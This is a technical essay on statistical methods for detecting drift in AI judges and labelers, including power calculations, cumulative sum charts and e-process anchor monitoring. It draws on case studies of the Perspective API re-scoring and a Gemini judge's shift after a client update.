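Comparing two judges takes the fewest labels when both label the same items, because the items they agree on cancel out. Suppose the new judge changes the label on 40 items in an anchor set of 1,000, or 4 percent. If only chance separated the two judges, about 20 labels would flip to harmful and 20 to harmless. With a drift of half a percentage point, one direction would average five more flips than the other, 22.5 against 17.5. But in 40 tosses of a fair coin, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about six (√40 ≈ 6.3), so chance alone could easily produce a difference of five.

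Divided by the 1,000 items, those 6.3 labels give the *standard error*, the typical size of the chance variation in the reading:

standard error = √(share of labels that flip / number of items) = √(0.04 / 1,000) ≈ 0.63 points

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the general formula, which builds on a test McNemar published in 1947. For a drift this small, the general formula reduces to the one above.

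The *minimum detectable drift* is the smallest shift that a design finds 80 percent of the time, using a two-sided test at the 5 percent level. It equals 2.8 standard errors, the definition that Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, also uses. A reading counts as significant when it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80 percent of readings to clear that limit, the true shift has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. In the example:

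minimum detectable drift = 2.8 × 0.63 ≈ 1.8 points

That corresponds to about 29 flips one way and 11 the other. A test between one round and the next would flag the half-point step only about 12 percent of the time. Turning the formula around gives the number of items that would find it 80 percent of the time:

items needed = 2.8² × 0.04 / 0.005² ≈ 12,500

The standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of items, so halving the minimum detectable drift takes four times as many items.

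A more consistent judge would help, but only up to a point. When Kaplan had the same model score 600 replies twice, 98.5 percent of the labels matched, so about 1.5 percent flipped with no change in the judge. If two successive labelers differed no more than that, detecting a shift of half a percentage point would still take about 4,700 items. Even with no random flips, 1,000 items would be too few. The shift would flip only five labels, and five flips all go in the same direction by chance one time in sixteen, which is too often to be significant at the 5 percent level.

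The formula matches an audit of video question answering. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compared two ways of choosing frames on 200 questions. Only one method was correct on 37 of them, which gave a minimum detectable effect of 8.5 points. In another comparison, one method trailed by 3.0 points on those 200 questions but led by 0.6 on the full 900. Neither difference was clearly distinguishable from zero, and even the direction of the difference in the small sample might have been wrong.

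Large shifts are much easier to find. Sunkavalli calculated that re-scoring 20 essays would catch four of the five version changes in the study at least 86 percent of the time. The smallest change, 19 points out of 1,000, would take about 100 essays. The score changes between versions had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points across essays, so by the same formula, detecting a shift of 5 points, or half a percent of the scale, would take roughly 700 to 3,400 essays. That is far fewer than 12,500, because a changed grade usually moves by a fraction of the scale, while a flipped label moves all the way across it. A judge's probabilities can also serve as graded scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends using them where possible, or averaging several answers to each question, to remove noise from the model's own randomness.

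The number of items can also overstate how much an anchor set measures, because ten rewordings of one prompt contain much less information than ten separate prompts. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the related questions roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. An anchor set with that much overlap would need about nine times as many items to be as precise as a set of unrelated items.

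All these numbers concern the wider material that the items represent. If a judge always gives the same answer to the same input, a single flipped label proves, without any statistics, that the judge has changed on that item. How far it has moved on everything else remains uncertain.

### Previous round or round zero

The same 1,000 items can reveal a smaller bias if researchers keep the round-zero judge's labels and compare every later judge's labels with them. With r = 1, each round adds half a point, so the distance from round zero passes the detectable 1.8 points in round four. With the same first step, it passes 1.8 points in round three if r = 1.2 and in round six if r = 0.8. A bias that levels off below 1.8 points, as it would with r = 0.8 and d = 0.3, can't be reliably detected with this set.

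The estimate of round four is somewhat optimistic because it assumes that only 4 percent of labels differ from round zero. Usually more labels flip as judges diverge. If 8 percent differed by round five, the minimum detectable drift would be 2.5 points, which the bias would only just have reached. In a bad case, where every round flips a different 4 percent of the items, the comparison would not become reliable until round 13. The same borderline items probably flip back and forth, so the real delay should be shorter.

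The human labels cancel out of this comparison because they are the same in every round. They are still needed to tell whether the judge has come to agree with people more or less.

A developer who checks each labeler only against its predecessor can miss all of this, because the check limits the change per round but not the total. Suppose the developer accepts a new labeler if the share it marks harmful is within two points of the previous labeler's share. Steps of half a point pass every time, and with r = 1 the labels have moved 5 points after ten rounds and 20 after forty.

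Medical researchers call this problem *bio-creep*. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than an existing one. *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes how a slightly inferior treatment can become the comparator in the next trial, so that effectiveness declines over time. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* works through four successive trials whose new treatments are 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent less effective than the original standard, although each trial compares its treatment only with the previous one. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* raises the same concern about heart stents and valves that manufacturers test only against the previous generation. *A victim of its own progress* recommends that trials of migraine drugs base the permitted loss of effectiveness at least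 partly on the original placebo-controlled trials, much as a labeling loop would use round zero.

The medical literature also shows how a test that is insensitive to differences can lead researchers to accept inferior treatments. If a tenth of the patients switch to the other treatment, the two groups look more alike, and the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior drug can rise from 2.5 percent to between 8 and 10 percent. An anchor set full of easy items would similarly make a drifting labeler look like its predecessors. A small anchor set would do the same if the rule is to accept any labeler that shows no significant difference.

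A stricter rule would require the whole 90 percent confidence interval around the difference from round zero to stay within the tolerance. With 1,000 items and 4 percent flips, that interval extends about one point on either side of the difference. If the tolerance were three points, a labeler drifting by half a point per round would typically fail around round four.

All this depends on keeping the same baseline. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) computes the baseline once, before monitoring begins. A change in the written policy is a good reason to set a new one, but each reset can hide the drift that has built up so far. A team that reset its baseline every three rounds would never see more than 1.5 points of drift. The team can avoid this by adjusting the old baseline by the difference between the same judge's scores under the old and new policies.

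### Different people labeling different items

When two fresh human panels label different items, nothing cancels. Suppose each panel disagrees with the judge on about 20 percent of its items. Each label then has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the comparison contains the noise of both panels:

labels needed per panel = 2.8² × (0.16 + 0.16) / drift²

Detecting a 5-point change in the disagreement rate takes about 1,000 labels from each panel, and detecting a half-point change takes about 100,000 from each. Checking for drift with two panels of that larger size would take more human labels than the whole helpfulness side of Constitutional AI used.

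Measuring the signed gap takes about a quarter more labels than measuring the disagreement rate, because opposite errors are scored +1 and −1, which are further apart than the 0 and 1 used for a match and a mismatch. The extra labels are usually worth collecting. If a judge misses 10 harmful answers in every 100 items and wrongly flags 10 harmless ones, while its successor misses 5 and wrongly flags 15, the disagreement rate stays at 20 percent but the signed gap moves by 10 points.

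Labels from the same person are also correlated, since some panelists may be consistently stricter than others. If each person labels 50 items and the correlation between any two of their labels is 0.02, the panel needs about twice as many labels as the formula gives. Having more people label fewer items each reduces the problem.

A comparison of judges alone needs far fewer items if both judges label the same ones. If two judges each mark about 30 percent of answers harmful on separate samples of 1,000, their rates would have to differ by 5.7 points for the comparison to be reliable. On shared items, a difference of 1.8 points would be enough, which means the same precision takes a tenth as many items. Kotawala found a smaller reduction in real data, a median factor of 2.15 across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard. Successive versions of one labeler presumably agree more often than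 rival models do, so the reduction should be larger for them.

### Adding up small deviations

A comparison with round zero normally uses only the latest reading. The *cumulative sum chart*, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced for quality control in 1954, also uses the earlier ones. It keeps a running total of how far the readings exceed a target, minus a small allowance each time, and returns to zero whenever the total would become negative:

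new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + reading − allowance)

An alarm follows when the total passes a limit. A second total, with the signs reversed, watches for movement the other way.

As an illustration, suppose that in every round the current judge and a saved copy of the round-zero judge score 1,000 newly drawn items. The reading is the difference between them in points, and its standard error is 0.63 as before. A common choice is an allowance of half a standard error, here 0.3 points, and a limit of five standard errors, here 3.2 points. Let the true bias level off at 1 point, as it would with r = 0.5 and d = 0.5. An invented run might go as follows:

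| Round | Reading | Reading minus 0.3 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 3.6 |

The total passes 3.2 in round six. On an ordinary control chart, each reading is judged separately, and the alarm is typically set at three standard errors, or 1.9 points. None of these readings reaches that level.

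The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the average waiting times for these settings. When nothing has changed, the cumulative sum chart raises a false alarm about once every 465 readings. It detects a lasting shift of half a standard error after 38 readings on average, compared with 155 for the ordinary chart. For a shift of one standard error, the averages are about 10 and 44. The ordinary chart is slightly faster for shifts of three standard errors or more.

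Half a standard error is about 0.3 points here, and few labeling loops will run for 38 rounds, so a chart with one reading per round would probably detect so small a bias too late. Taking several readings per round on different items shortens the wait but requires more items. The waiting times also assume that the shift happens all at once, whereas a repeated bias produces a slope. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026), which applies methods in the tradition of Page to language model monitoring, makes the same assumption.

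Fresh items are important for the chart. On one frozen set, the changes from round to round add up to the difference between the latest round and round zero. Adding up the differences from round zero instead would count the same sampling error from choosing the items every round, and that error alone could push the total past the limit.

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes cumulative sum charts for tracking how often clinicians disagree with an AI judge on audited cases. An alarm would prompt a review of the system, the judge, the rubric and the mix of cases, since a change in any of them could raise disagreement. The same kind of chart can track the signed gap.

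Frequent checking has a drawback with any method. Ten independent tests at the 5 percent level produce at least one false alarm 40 percent of the time. Li simulated the common practice of re-testing the gap between judge and humans after every new score, and it gave false alarms in 75 percent of data streams where nothing had changed. The Page–Hinkley detector, a relative of Page's chart, kept false alarms within its limit when carefully calibrated, but it found a real, small change in a judge only 8 percent of the time. Li prefers an e-process, a running measure of evidence that people can check at any time without raising the false-alarm rate.

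### Errors that more labels do not reduce

The calculations so far cover random error, which shrinks as the number of items grows. Systematic error shifts every reading in the same direction, and adding items does not reduce it. Sunkavalli had each judge grade every essay three times, which made the average grade more repeatable, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still graded the essays 189 points below the human reference.

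Kaplan points out that a judge's biases cancel in a measurement of change if they are the same before and after. Errors do harm when they change along with the labeler, for example because the instructions were revised or a later panel was trained differently. If a reworded instruction adds half a point in every round, a sample of 12,500 items will detect a half-point step quite reliably, but the team may attribute it to the wrong cause.

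The choice of items can also introduce a systematic error. Suppose a tenth of all material is borderline, and a 5-point shift on that tenth accounts for the entire half-point of overall drift. An anchor set of clear cases, like the conversations on which Bai and colleagues' reviewers agreed, would show no drift however many items it contained. If all the random flips also occur in the borderline tenth, 40 percent of labels there would flip, and about 1,250 borderline items would be enough to find the 5-point shift, a tenth of the 12,500 needed when sampling everything. The team would have to choose those items before seeing how later judges label them, and divide the measured shift by ten to estimate the drift across all material. A set of only borderline items would still miss any shift that began among the clear cases.

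## Labeling services that change without notice

The previous calculations assume that researchers know when a judge changes. Often they don't, because another company runs the judge and can update it under the same name. An update can change the labels the service returns. In two well-documented cases, researchers sent the same text twice and got different labels.

### Perspective API

In 2017, Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective API, a free service that scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1, where "toxic" roughly means rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 research papers that used or studied it. Some researchers used its scores as training labels for models and then evaluated those models with the same service. Jigsaw retrained it without giving users a version number and warned that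 it could not announce every update.

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by re-scoring RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from web pages. Each sentence is split into a prompt and its continuation, and researchers give the prompts to language models to see whether the models continue with something toxic. The collection's creators had scored everything with Perspective by September 2020, and Pozzobon and colleagues scored it again in February 2023.

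With a cutoff of 0.5, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports this as a 49 percent drop, but its counts give 46 percent. The average prompt score fell from 0.29 to 0.19. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way.

Many of the new scores were clearly better. The harmless fragment "Are you developing an IoT product" had scored 0.78 and now scored 0.02, while several obscene sentences that the old version had passed now scored above 0.5. But old and new scores can't be compared, even when the new ones are better.

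The collection probably exaggerates how much more lenient the service became on ordinary text. It contains 25,000 sentences selected from each quarter of the old scale. Highly toxic sentences are rare on the web, so the top quarter must have included many harmless ones that the old version had scored too high. Any new version with different mistakes would lower those scores. After the re-scoring, the top quarter of the scale held only 5,228 sentences.

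### Why copied scores misled researchers

The HELM benchmark, a public comparison of language models, scored each model's answers with Perspective when it added that model. By April 2023 it covered 37 models, and its table mixed scores from different versions of Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored all the stored answers at once. HELM's main toxicity measure is the share of answers that count as toxic, with the least toxic model ranked first. On this measure, re-scoring changed the values of 13 models and the ranks of 24. Among OpenAI's models, text-curie-001 went from 10.7 to 9.0 percent and rose from 35th to 23rd place, while text-davinci-002 stayed at 10.1 percent but fell three places because other models overtook it.

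Copying scores from older papers caused the same problem. UDDIA, a method for making a model's output less toxic, was published only months before the re-scoring, but its developers had copied the scores for competing methods from a 2021 paper. UDDIA's published toxicity score was 33.2 percent, calculated by taking the highest score among 25 continuations of each prompt and averaging across prompts. Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored the same text and got 23.6 percent. When they also re-scored the competing methods, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to them than it had in the published comparison.

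Suppose two methods produce equally toxic text, which the service scores at 40 percent in 2021 and 32 percent in 2022. A researcher who copies the old method's 2021 score and measures the new method in 2022 will report an eight-point improvement that comes entirely from the change in the service.

Re-scoring only the models' answers doesn't fully solve this, because researchers usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and they would still be sorting the prompts by their old scores. When Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored only the answers, models looked less toxic than when they re-scored the prompts too, presumably because the old toxic group contained so many harmless prompts.

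### What researchers use instead

Nobody will be able to repeat this test with Perspective once the service closes. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, that will happen after December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw won't directly help users move to another tool. To preserve a record, Hartmann and colleagues scored 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets between May and August 2026. They stored the time of each query because the service gives no version number. Researchers can compare a new classifier with Perspective by scoring the same texts, but the archive holds only scores and identifiers, so the original datasets must remain available.

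There is no single replacement. Researchers and platforms now use moderation models such as OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard, or prompt a general language model with a written policy. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested those four moderation models and four general ones on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed. None of the eight reliably matched the judgments of annotators from those groups.

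Some of the replacements can also change without notice. OpenAI offers its moderation model as "omni-moderation-latest", and Hartmann and colleagues note that the model behind that name may change. Researchers can download the weights of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma and keep a fixed copy, but the labels also depend on the policy in the prompt, and researchers track prompt versions no more carefully than they tracked versions of Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that researchers use downloadable models with clear version numbers and publish the prompt and settings of any language model they use to rate toxicity.

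### A Gemini judge that changed within a day

Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, studied whether compressing a language model changes how it responds to stereotypes. Two judges, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, sorted the answers into six classes. An answer belonged in "endorse" if it treated the stereotype as true, and in "comply" if it went along with a loaded request without asserting the stereotype. A day after the first scoring, Ferrara had both judges score 150 of the answers again, including 75 that Gemini had put in "endorse":

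| Judge | Left "endorse" | Entered "endorse" | Same endorse-or-not label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 24 | 0 | 84.0% |
| Claude | 0 | 7 | 95.3% |

Of the 24 answers that changed from "endorse", 17 became "comply". Ferrara had not changed anything. The likely cause is an automatic update, between the two rounds, to the command-line client, the program that passes requests to Gemini. After the update, the client added about 520 tokens (word pieces) of its own text before Ferrara's prompt.

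A client's built-in instructions can affect a model's ratings. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had language models review conference papers and replaced one client's built-in instructions with a single line. The share of papers that Claude Opus 4.6 rated for acceptance fell from 82 to 57 percent, while Opus 5.5 gave all 24 papers the same ratings as before. Ferrara's explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. The best test would be to run the old and new clients side by side, but Ferrara had not recorded which client versions were used before the change.

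#### Why the direction matters

Chance alone should move about as many answers into a class as out of it. If each of 24 changes were equally likely to be into or out of "endorse", all 24 would be out of it about once in 17 million tries.

That figure overstates the evidence, because half of the sample came from the "endorse" class, compared with 28 percent of the full set of 1,600 answers. The sample therefore had more answers that could leave the class and fewer that could enter it, so with an unchanged judge, about five answers would leave for every two that entered. If the answers were independent, all 24 changes would then be departures about once in 2,700 tries, which still makes chance a poor explanation.

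A *null test* compares two samples from the same unchanged model to measure how much movement comes from noise alone. When Guo re-ran four models on the same papers, between one and five papers per model switched between rejection and acceptance. In the two models with three or more switches, papers moved in both directions. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, by contrast, 15 of 22 papers moved down and none moved up.

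Claude may also have shifted slightly, despite the 95.3 percent agreement in the table. All seven changes were to "endorse", and if either direction were equally likely, seven changes would all go the same way only one time in 64. Ferrara treats Claude as the stable judge, which is fair when the alternative is Gemini.

The change in Gemini also affected the study's results. Ferrara regenerated one mildly compressed model's answers because the first set had come from a different version of the software that ran the model. With the first set, Gemini's labels showed the compressed model endorsing stereotypes 0.4 points less often than the uncompressed one. With the new set, they showed it doing so 7.0 points less often, because Gemini had labeled the uncompressed model's answers before the change and the new ones after it. Claude's labels showed almost no difference either time. Someone who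 had used only Gemini might have concluded that compression made the model less biased.

As with Perspective, the new labels may have been more accurate. In a check on a different set of answers, one human annotator labeled 14.8 percent as endorsing, compared with 21.2 percent in Gemini's earlier labels. The change also varied between groups of answers, so a single correction to all old scores would not have worked. When Ferrara re-scored other groups on a later day, Gemini's endorsement rate fell from 12.5 to 8.5 percent in one and from 19.7 to 16.1 percent in another, but rose from 18.9 to 20.4 percent in a third.

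### What to store and what to re-score

Researchers need to keep the raw text, because they can't re-score an output if they have stored only its score. Pozzobon and colleagues could do their study only because earlier researchers had released or shared their models' outputs.

Every label should also come with a record of the judge's exact version, the full prompt, the settings, the date and the client software. Ferrara recorded the judge's name, the rubric and the dates, but none of these revealed that the client had changed. The change showed up in the number of input tokens, which takes almost no effort to log.

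Even a small version change can greatly alter a model's judgments. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), replacing Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 as a judge of research proposals changed 59 percent of the entries in the top 30 percent. The new version gave 93 percent of proposals the same score, so it could hardly rank them. Comparing average scores could miss this, which is a good reason to compare the whole distribution.

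Before comparing two periods, researchers should have one judge score material from both. It doesn't have to be the original judge, so this will still be possible after Perspective closes. A sample of the old material may be enough. Ferrara fixed the client at one version and re-scored samples of 150 older answers on the same day as the newer ones. In that batch, an uncompressed model endorsed stereotypes in 8.5 percent of answers and a slightly compressed version in 11.2 percent, a difference of 2.7 points. The uncompressed model's original score was 12.5 percent, so using the old figure would have made the compressed version look less biased. (The difference of 2.7 points is small enough to be noise, but the comparison with the old score would have been wrong in any case.)

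For benchmarks that keep adding models, Pozzobon and colleagues recommend re-scoring a fixed control set with every addition. If the control set's scores change, the maintainers should re-score all earlier models, and mark or remove those they can't re-score. Formal methods, such as the one Li proposes, can help determine whether a shift comes from the judge or from the system it scores.

The best way to link two versions of a judge is to score some material with both while both are available. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the essay study when its provider restricted it as a legacy model. Human scores can also link two versions. Calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays reduced the 133-point drop between two later Sonnet versions to an average of 0.1 points.

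In a labeling loop, re-scoring can happen after the next model has been trained on the labels. If the service changed halfway through a round, that model has learned from two different standards, and the developer would have to relabel the data and train again.

### Why slow changes are harder to see

Gemini's change was large, moving 32 percent of the 75 sampled answers out of "endorse", which would be about nine points across the full set. A half-point drift would have moved only one or two of the sampled answers, fewer than the seven that changed for Claude.

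A sudden change also happens at a particular time. Ferrara had labels from just before and just after the change, could connect it to a software update, and had a second judge that didn't show the same drop. With slow drift, re-scoring yesterday's answers would show almost no difference, and even a comparison with round zero might not point to a single update as the cause.

Perspective may have changed suddenly or gradually. The RealToxicityPrompts scores come from two dates more than two years apart, so they show the total change but not whether it came from one major retraining or many small ones. HELM had been running for only about six months when its scores turned out to be out of date, so at least some of the change was recent. The change became visible only when someone rescored the old text. Smaller changes have probably gone unnoticed in other services, since researchers had less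 reason to check.

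## A frozen human-labeled anchor set for detecting a changed judge

Researchers discovered the changes in Perspective and Gemini only because they scored old text again. Yitao Li's *Who Drifted* makes this rescoring a routine part of monitoring. The judge keeps scoring an anchor set alongside its normal work, and an alarm goes off if its scores on the anchors change.

In Li's example, a company monitors a chatbot. A cheap judge scores every answer, a stronger judge scores 30 percent of them, and an alarm goes off if quality seems to fall on any topic. Lower scores could mean the chatbot got worse or the stronger judge got harsher. Developers face the same ambiguity when a labeler marks more answers harmful than it used to.

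To tell the two apart, Li sets aside up to 200 items with human scores before monitoring starts. At regular intervals, the strong judge scores one of these anchors, picked at random. The chatbot has no influence on the anchors, so only a change in the judge can move their scores. With all scores on a scale from 0 to 1, each re-scored anchor gives

gap = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2

A gap of 0.5 means that the judge's score matches the human label, and a higher gap means that the judge scored higher than the label. The baseline is the original judge's average gap over the whole anchor set. A judge that has always scored 0.1 above the human labels has a baseline of 0.55, and it triggers no alarm as long as its average gap stays there.

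### Betting that the judge has changed

Li's alarm uses an *e-process*, so people can check it after every anchor. An e-process measures evidence as the winnings from a series of bets. An imaginary bettor starts with $1 and bets that the judge now scores higher than before. After each anchor,

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + stake × (gap − baseline))

With a baseline of 0.50 and a stake of 1, a gap of 0.60 multiplies the wealth by 1.10, and a gap of 0.45 multiplies it by 0.95. Gains and losses balance on average if the judge hasn't changed, but if it has become more generous, gains outweigh losses and the wealth tends to grow exponentially. A second bet with the sign reversed tests for a harsher judge.

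The stake depends only on earlier gaps, because a bettor who could see the next gap before choosing a stake would win even without drift. The stake rises when the earlier gaps have mostly fallen on one side of the baseline.

Jean Ville proved in 1939 that in a fair game that starts with $1, the chance of ever reaching $100 is at most 1 percent, however long the game lasts. One of Li's data sets has scores for five qualities, so there are ten bets, one in each direction for each quality. With an alarm at $100, the chance that any of the ten ever gives a false alarm is at most 10 percent. In general,

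alarm threshold = 2 × number of qualities / allowed false-alarm rate

Li's rule then combines the two alarms into a verdict. If neither goes off, the verdict is "none". The verdict is "judge" if the anchor alarm goes off before the quality alarm or within a set waiting period after it. If the waiting period ends without an anchor alarm, the verdict is "system", meaning the chatbot. When both the chatbot and the judge have changed, the intended verdict is still "judge", because we can't tell from a changed judge's scores whether the chatbot got worse.

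### How often it found a real version change

Li tested the method on two collections of about 1,500 human-rated items. HelpSteer2 contains assistant answers rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts, rated on four qualities. Neither collection has harm labels. Li simulated streams of 1,200 items from stored scores, with any change starting at item 300, and ran each condition with 60 random seeds.

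In the subtlest test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the strong judge. On HelpSteer2, average scores rose by 0.02 to 0.07 for four qualities and fell by 0.008 for correctness. On TL;DR, all four rose by 0.03 to 0.07.

| Anchors | Re-scored | Re-scorings after the change | Found, HelpSteer2 | Found, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | One per 20 items | 45 | 7% | 7% |
| 150 | One per 8 items | 112 | 62% | 38% |
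| 200 | One per 5 items | 180 | 100% | 83% |

A rough formula explains most of this pattern. If the bettor's stakes are close to ideal,

re-scorings needed ≈ 2 × ln(threshold) × variance / shift²

If the difference between the judge's score and the human score has a standard deviation of 0.25 across anchors, the bettor needs about 110 re-scorings to reach $100 after a shift of 0.072, the largest in HelpSteer2. The median detection in the best HelpSteer2 setting took 498 items, or about 100 re-scorings. With only 45 available, most runs ended before the bettor reached $100.

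Li changed the number of anchors and the frequency of re-scoring together, so the table can't show which mattered more. A separate test kept the number of anchors at 200 and gave the judge a stricter prompt. The median detection took 430 items with an anchor after every fifth item and 830 with one after every twentieth, so frequency matters on its own.

In the best setting, the e-process gave false alarms in 2 of 60 unchanged streams on each data set. Re-testing the gap with a z-test after every score gave false alarms in 67 percent of unchanged streams on TL;DR and 75 percent on HelpSteer2. In 16 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs with a change, the z-test went off before the change. The calibrated Page–Hinkley detector found the version change in 40 percent of runs on TL;DR but only 8 percent on HelpSteer2.

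These figures may slightly understate the false alarms in a live service. Li's unchanged judge returned the same stored score every time, so the baseline was exact. A judge whose answers vary from call to call would need several scores per anchor for an accurate baseline.

### How too few anchors blame the wrong thing

If a judge becomes harsher, it gives lower scores to both the chatbot's answers and the anchors. Both alarms then move closer to going off, and the verdict depends on which goes off first. Li tested this with a large artificial drop of 0.25 in the judge's scores and a waiting period of 50 items.

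With 200 anchors and frequent re-scoring, the median anchor alarm on HelpSteer2 came 120 items after the judge changed, and the change was correctly attributed to the judge in all 60 runs. With 50 anchors and infrequent re-scoring, the median anchor alarm came after 420 items, about 300 items later than the quality alarm and long after the waiting period had ended. The change was attributed to the chatbot, which hadn't changed, in 48 of the 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 58 of 60 on TL;DR.

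The mistake would be especially harmful in a labeling loop. A developer who believes the assistant has become more harmful will probably give it more harmlessness training, using labels from the judge that has become too strict. The assistant would then learn to meet the stricter standard, and the training would seem to have worked when the assistant was next scored.

A longer waiting period reduces the error. In the test with the stricter prompt, Li used 120 runs on each data set, and half of those runs also included a worse chatbot. Extending the waiting period from 50 to 300 items cut the number of runs that wrongly blamed the chatbot alone from 29 to 10 on HelpSteer2 and from 5 to 0 on TL;DR. The longer wait didn't increase false alarms, but it delayed every correct "system" verdict.

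The change to Gemini 3.5 Flash never led to a "system" verdict. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the quality alarm responded only to falling scores and the new judge gave higher ones. A monitor that responded to rises as well as falls could have wrongly attributed that change to the chatbot too.

### Slow drift instead of one step

Every change that Li studied happened in one step and then stayed the same size. A labeling loop might instead shift the labels by another half a percentage point each round. By the formula above, the number of re-scorings needed to detect a shift is inversely proportional to the square of its size. Detecting a lasting shift of half a point (0.005) would therefore take about 23,000 re-scorings, compared with about 110 for a shift of 0.072.

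A growing bias eventually becomes large enough to detect. For example, a harm judge might disagree with people on 20 percent of anchors, re-score 200 anchors per round and drift by half a point each round. With one label and two directions, the alarm threshold is $20. Even with ideal stakes, the bettor would typically reach it only in round nine, after a total drift of 4.5 points. Real stakes depend on the average of past gaps, which lags behind a growing bias, so round ten is more likely.

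A long quiet period makes detection slower still, because the bettor may lose money before the drift begins and then has to win it back. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) avoids this by starting a new bet at every observation and adding up the winnings, but its guarantee is weaker. A threshold of 100 ensures that the first false alarm takes at least 100 observations on average, but no longer limits the chance of ever getting one.

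Li's guaranteed limit on false alarms also applies only while the judge is unchanged, but every round of a labeling loop brings a new judge. The developer already knows that the judge has changed and wants to know whether the changes add up in one direction. Suppose a new labeler flips 8 of 200 anchor labels at random, five one way and three the other. That imbalance stays the same however often the judge re-scores those anchors, so with enough re-scoring the bettor will raise an alarm even though the flips were random.

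When the developer knows the labeler has changed, it is simpler to have the new labeler score every anchor once and compare the results with round zero. The e-process is more useful when someone else runs the judge and might change it at any time.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) applies an e-process to a loop that updates its own preference model. The test compares each update with a frozen reference instead of the previous version, and rejects the update if there is enough evidence that the average deviation exceeds a set tolerance. It counts the size of each deviation regardless of direction, so opposite shifts don't cancel. But in the paper's coding runs, the reference was a neutral default that treated all options as equally good, so the test limited drift from that default, which may be quite different from what people prefer.

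*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* tested whether repeated revisions exploit a judge's peculiarities. A model revised 40 research proposals six times using one judge's feedback. These revisions improved the proposals' scores, but not measurably more than general revisions did when a different judge scored the results. The data rule out an extra gain of 0.26 standard deviations or more, but smaller effects remain possible and could build up over more rounds.

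### What the human labels add

Simple algebra shows why human labels cancel out of a comparison with round zero. If y₀ is the judge's score for an item in round zero, y_t its score in round t, and h the human score, then

(y_t − h) − (y₀ − h) = y_t − y₀

Suppose a judge used to mark 33 percent of the anchors harmful and now marks 36 percent. Its rate has risen by three points, whatever the human labels are. If people marked 30 percent harmful, the signed gap has grown from three points to six. If they marked 40 percent, the judge's rate is now closer to the human rate, four points below it instead of seven.

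Detecting drift therefore doesn't require human labels, and adding unlabeled items takes little more than running the judge on them. Detecting a half-point change takes about 12,500 items if 4 percent of the labels flip. A team that could afford human labels for 1,000 items could have both judges score those and another 11,500 unlabeled items. It could then measure drift on the whole set and use the labeled items to estimate roughly how the judge compares with people.

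In Li's bets, the human labels cancel only on average, because each bet compares the gap on one randomly chosen anchor with the average gap of the whole set. Ordinary differences between anchors therefore add noise. Comparing each anchor's new score with its round-zero score removes most of that noise. For the harm judge described above, which disagrees with people on 20 percent of anchors and flips its label on 4 percent, this reduces the variance from 0.20 to 0.04, so about a fifth as many re-scorings would be enough.

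### Opposite shifts on different topics

The average score on the anchor set can stay the same even when the judge has changed a lot. Suppose half the anchors concern medicine and half concern computer security. If a new judge's rate of harmful labels rises 6 percentage points on the medical answers and falls 6 points on the security answers, the average doesn't change. The next assistant trained on those labels would learn to be more cautious about medicine and less cautious about security, and a single anchor score would not reveal either shift.

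*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* found a similar pattern when Gemma 4 replaced Gemma 3 as a judge of research proposals. The researchers divided the proposals into thirds by human reviewers' overall scores. The new judge was stricter on the weakest third by 0.80 standard deviations, but more lenient on the middle third by 0.20 and on the strongest by 0.43. Across all proposals, it was only 0.11 stricter, which could have been due to chance.

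No single adjustment could correct this. When the researchers used anchors to predict the new Gemma scores from the old ones, every method did worse than leaving the old scores unchanged. The average error was 1.01 points without adjustment and 1.20 after adding the same amount to every score.

The remedy is to divide the anchors into *strata* (groups such as topics, languages, or clear and borderline cases) and report each group's shift separately. Li kept the anchors in one pool because a judge's drift probably affects all topics and separate bets would each have fewer anchors. But Li did use strata in the part of the monitor that watched the chatbot. When a mild fall in quality affected only creative writing, the pooled monitor detected it in none of the runs. The monitor with separate topics detected it in almost three quarters of them when the strong judge scored 30 percent of items.

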